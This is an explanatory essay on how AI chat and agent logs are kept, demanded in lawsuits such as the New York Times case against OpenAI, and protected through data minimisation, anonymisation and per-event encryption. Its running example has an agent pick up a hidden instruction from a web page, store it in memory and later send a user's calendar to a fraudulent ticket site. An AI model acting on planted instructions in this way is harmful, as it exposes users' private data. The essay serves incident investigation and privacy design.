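An agent's logs can also expose people who never used the service. To add a train journey to a calendar, the agent may read nearby appointments that name the user's doctor and colleagues. If it also has access to email, its log may contain years of messages from friends who don't know the agent exists. The user can't accept the provider's terms on behalf of everyone who has written to them. When an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, its transcript may also contain the data it took, so keeping the transcript as evidence means keeping a copy of the stolen data.

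Chat logs also lack the legal protection that the US gives cockpit recordings, so litigants can seek the logs through the ordinary process for obtaining evidence. Publishers did this on a very large scale in 2025.

### The court order that stopped OpenAI's deletions

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The Times and other publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work in its answers, but OpenAI's routine deletions removed some of those answers every day. On 13 May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting them, according to Mashable's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025).

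The order required OpenAI to set aside all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the services affected: the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and the API for customers without a zero data retention agreement. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. When users of the affected ChatGPT versions deleted a chat, it disappeared from their screens, but OpenAI kept a copy.

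OpenAI called the demand sweeping and unnecessary, asked the judge to reconsider, and appealed. It stored the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations.

The two sides later agreed to end the preservation duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

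OpenAI says the remaining data comes from April to September 2025. It probably starts in April because OpenAI's deletion process takes 30 days, so a chat that a user deleted in late April would still have been on the servers when the order arrived.

The publishers also wanted a sample of chats to examine. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that the publishers first asked for 120 million logs and that OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million. OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, but it reportedly had so many redactions that the court called it unusable.

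The smaller sample didn't necessarily hurt the publishers' case. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples, give or take four or five. A sample of 120 million would contain about 120, give or take 11. The larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the rate, but 20 examples are enough to show that the problem exists. Heavy redaction does more damage, because investigators can't compare an answer with a newspaper article if the matching words have been removed.

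In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for its handling of evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* summarises the accusation that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for the publishers' work. The publishers also allege that, before the lawsuit, OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own analysis. If this is true, OpenAI's argument that anonymising chats would be too burdensome was weaker than it appeared. The main copyright dispute was still awaiting a ruling on 2 November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

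The court in this dispute replaced a 30-day deletion period with indefinite retention for a large share of ChatGPT's users, although nobody was investigating harm to users or anything users had done. An operator therefore can't promise to delete data after a short period, and only data it never stored is safe from such an order.

### When users and families need the logs

The same logs can be a person's best evidence against the company. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint quotes at length from the ChatGPT conversations they had found on his phone. If he had deleted those conversations, his family might never have known about them, and OpenAI would normally have erased its own copy within 30 days.

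The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, also sued OpenAI in December 2025. Adams's son had killed her and then himself, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. He had posted some of the conversations online, but according to the complaint, OpenAI declined to give the estate the full logs. The estate therefore needed a record of the son's conversations, and neither he nor Adams was alive to consent.

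A living user is in a better position. Ezell and colleagues note that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. EU law also entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, but this right does not cover the dead, and a victim can't use it to read another person's chats.

Deleting chats early protects users from the publishers' lawyers but deprives some families of evidence, and the operator can't know in advance which it will do in a given case. The 2025 order required OpenAI to keep a huge number of deleted chats, but it did not resolve this conflict. OpenAI could use the chats only to meet legal obligations, so a family would probably have needed its own court order to see one.

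### What data minimisation requires

The data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) means in practice that an operator has to state a purpose before justifying each kind of data it keeps. A related rule, purpose limitation, restricts later uses, so a company that keeps chats to investigate incidents can't freely use them for advertising.

These rules still apply when the law requires logging. The GDPR allows data processing to meet a legal obligation, so an operator that must keep logs under the AI Act does not need each user's consent. But the obligation justifies processing only the data needed to fulfil it. The AI Act requires records of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, not a copy of every conversation. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

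Deciding what is necessary is difficult because the operator must do it before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the train assistant reads 40 appointments in a user's calendar and adds one journey. Logging the new entry is enough to show that it did its job. But if the assistant later leaks the calendar, investigators will want to know which appointments it had read.

One compromise is to log a fingerprint of the calendar instead of its contents. An investigator can then ask the user for a copy and check that it matches what the agent read. This keeps the doctor's name off the provider's servers, but it fails if the user has since changed the calendar and has no old copy.

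Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence an operator logs from what it later discloses in an incident report. An operator can therefore keep a full record but let few people read it. Separating the two also helps against an attack they describe, in which someone deliberately causes an incident that a company must report, hoping the report will reveal confidential information. However, the GDPR applies to stored data even if nobody reads it, so limiting disclosure does not by itself justify keeping everything.

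### One complaint and a thousand events

Suppose the train assistant has taken 1,000 actions for one user over several months. In action 212, it read a hidden instruction on a web page and saved it to memory. In action 871, it opened the user's calendar, and in action 872, it sent the contents to a fraudulent ticket site. An investigator needs only those three events, not the other 997, which include a journey to a fertility clinic and a draft letter of resignation.

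Under a **zero data retention** agreement, the provider has none of the 1,000 events. The company that built the train assistant may have its own log, but the provider's record of the model's reasoning no longer exists. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules for these agreements could at least reduce misuse. Those rules would help with malicious customers, but not with this complaint, where both the customer and the user were honest.

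The provider can remove identifiers by replacing names, addresses and account numbers with codes. If it always uses the same code for the same person, an investigator can still follow that person through the log. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing anonymised user and session identifiers, and including only redacted logs in incident reports. With identifiers removed, the investigator in the example could read the hidden instruction and see that a calendar went to the wrong site, but might not learn which friends and doctors to warn.

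Free text is hard to anonymise because ordinary details can together identify someone. In a service with 100 million users, suppose one user in 1,000 lives in a certain town, one in 1,000 has a certain job and one in 100 has a certain illness. If these facts are independent, on average only one user will match all three. Software that removes identifying details also misses some. If each of 20 million chats contained one name and a program caught 99.9% of them, 20,000 names would remain. A stricter program would catch more but would also remove material that investigators need, as reportedly happened with OpenAI's sample.

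The British advice on cockpit audio is easier to follow than similar advice for AI logs would be, because a person can listen to one recording after an incident, already knowing which part is relevant. An AI provider would have to redact millions of sessions automatically, without knowing which details will matter.

In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without showing analysts individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that could still identify someone. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with train journeys, but would not see who they are.

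This is useful for finding trends and coordinated misuse. In the example, it might reveal a rise in sessions where agents sent calendars to ticket sites, if enough users had the same problem. It could not show actions 212, 871 and 872 to the investigator. If this user was the only victim, the rule that protects small groups would probably hide the incident altogether.

Aggregates can also leak information about individual reports. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows the publication rules can submit false reports to expose real ones. Suppose a regulator publishes a category of incident only once it has ten reports. A company that wants to know whether a competitor has reported a certain failure could file nine false reports under that category. If the regulator then publishes the category, the company learns that at least one other report exists. Adding random noise to the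 published numbers makes this harder, but also hides small changes that investigators may care about.

The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt every event separately. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, one master secret generates a key for each batch of 100 events, and each batch key generates a key for every event in the batch. The calculation works in only one direction, so someone who holds an event's key can't work out the batch key or the key to any other event.

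The investigator would proceed as follows:

1. The operator supplies the list of 1,000 records. Each shows the time and the name of the tool, but not the contents.
2. The investigator picks out the calendar access and the request that followed it, and asks for the keys to 871 and 872.
3. The contents of these events lead back to the instruction in the agent's memory, and the investigator asks for the key to 212.
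4. With each key, the investigator decrypts one event and checks that its hash matches the record.
5. The investigator uses the Merkle tree to confirm that the record belongs to the published batch.

If each key is 32 bytes long, the operator hands over 96 bytes of keys for the three events, and the other 997 stay sealed. Proving that an event belongs to its batch of 100 takes seven hashes, which adds 672 bytes for the three events.

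The third step is the weak point because it assumes that the investigator can trace the stolen calendar directly to the right web page. If they can't, they also can't search the encrypted text for suspicious instructions, so they have to ask for more keys, perhaps dozens of times, or rely on the operator to search. The METR investigators needed to read whole transcripts to understand what the agents in the Hugging Face attack were doing, and reading three events at a time would not have been enough. Even without the encrypted text, the times and tool names in the unencrypted list might show that a user contacted a clinic every Tuesday.

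Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their scheme works only if the operator cooperates and nobody forces it to disclose more. If a court demands the batch keys instead of the event keys, the investigator gets one key for actions 201 to 300 and another for actions 801 to 900. Together they open 200 events, 197 of them irrelevant. The master secret would open everything. The paper suggests that future systems could use zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish that a hidden event satisfied some rule without revealing the event. Such a proof could show whether the user had approved an action, but an investigator who doesn't yet know what to ask still has to read the text.

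An operator can also delete encrypted data by destroying every copy of its key. This helps when backups sit in several data centres, because destroying a small key is easier than finding every copy of a conversation. It also works with a tamper-evident log, where removing an entry would leave a visible break. The log can keep the entry's hash after the contents become unreadable.

In the Agent Flight Recorder's design, destroying one event's key does not erase the event, because the key can be regenerated from the batch key. To erase only the journey to the fertility clinic, the operator would have to re-encrypt the other 99 events in the batch with new keys and destroy the batch key. The operator would also have to replace the master secret, because it can regenerate the batch key. A separate random key for each conversation would make individual deletions much simpler, but the operator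 would have to store many more keys.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person. The hash can also give away a deleted entry that was short and predictable. If the only unknown in an entry were a price under £500, somebody could calculate the hash for each of the 50,000 possible prices and see which one matched. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, and destroying that number with the key, would prevent this.

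Once a key is destroyed, investigators cannot recover the data it encrypted. A dishonest employee could therefore erase a year of evidence in a moment by destroying the right key. The operator should require two people to approve each key's destruction, and a legal hold must cover the keys as well as the data.

| Method | What the investigator gets from the provider | Cost to the investigation |
|---|---|---|
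| Full log | All 1,000 events | None, but the investigator can read 997 irrelevant events |
| Zero data retention | Nothing | The provider's whole record; the customer may have another |
| Identifiers removed | 1,000 edited events | Details of who was affected, and any evidence the software removed by mistake |
| Aggregate analysis | Themes and counts across many users | All three events |
| A key for each event | Three readable events and a list of the rest | No search of the sealed text; delays while requesting more keys |
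| Keys destroyed | A list of times and tool names | The contents, permanently |

A key for each event is the best of these methods for agents that can act on outside systems, because the provider can keep records for a long time without giving every investigator access to the whole archive. In ordinary chats, a single message often makes little sense alone, so the provider could use one key for each conversation instead.

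### Legal limits on using chat logs

Encryption can't protect the other 997 events if a court orders the operator to hand over the master secret. Only the law can, and the rules on cockpit recordings offer a model. A judge could review the requested chats in private, release only those that the case requires, and forbid any other use. These limits would also make longer retention easier to accept, because users have less to fear from an archive that few people can open.

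Pustozerova and colleagues point to another part of aviation law, the EU's system for reporting safety occurrences. It requires reporting, removes identities and avoids punishing the people who report. A similar system for AI services could encourage companies and their staff to disclose incidents without publishing the conversations involved.

An AI version of the cockpit rules, however, would need a broader exception than the pilots want. IFALPA would allow no use of a recording outside the safety investigation. Applied to chat logs, that rule would stop publishers from searching strangers' conversations, but it would also prevent the Adams estate from using the logs in court. A fairer rule would let people harmed by a service seek the conversations connected with that harm and make it much harder for anyone else to demand chats in bulk.
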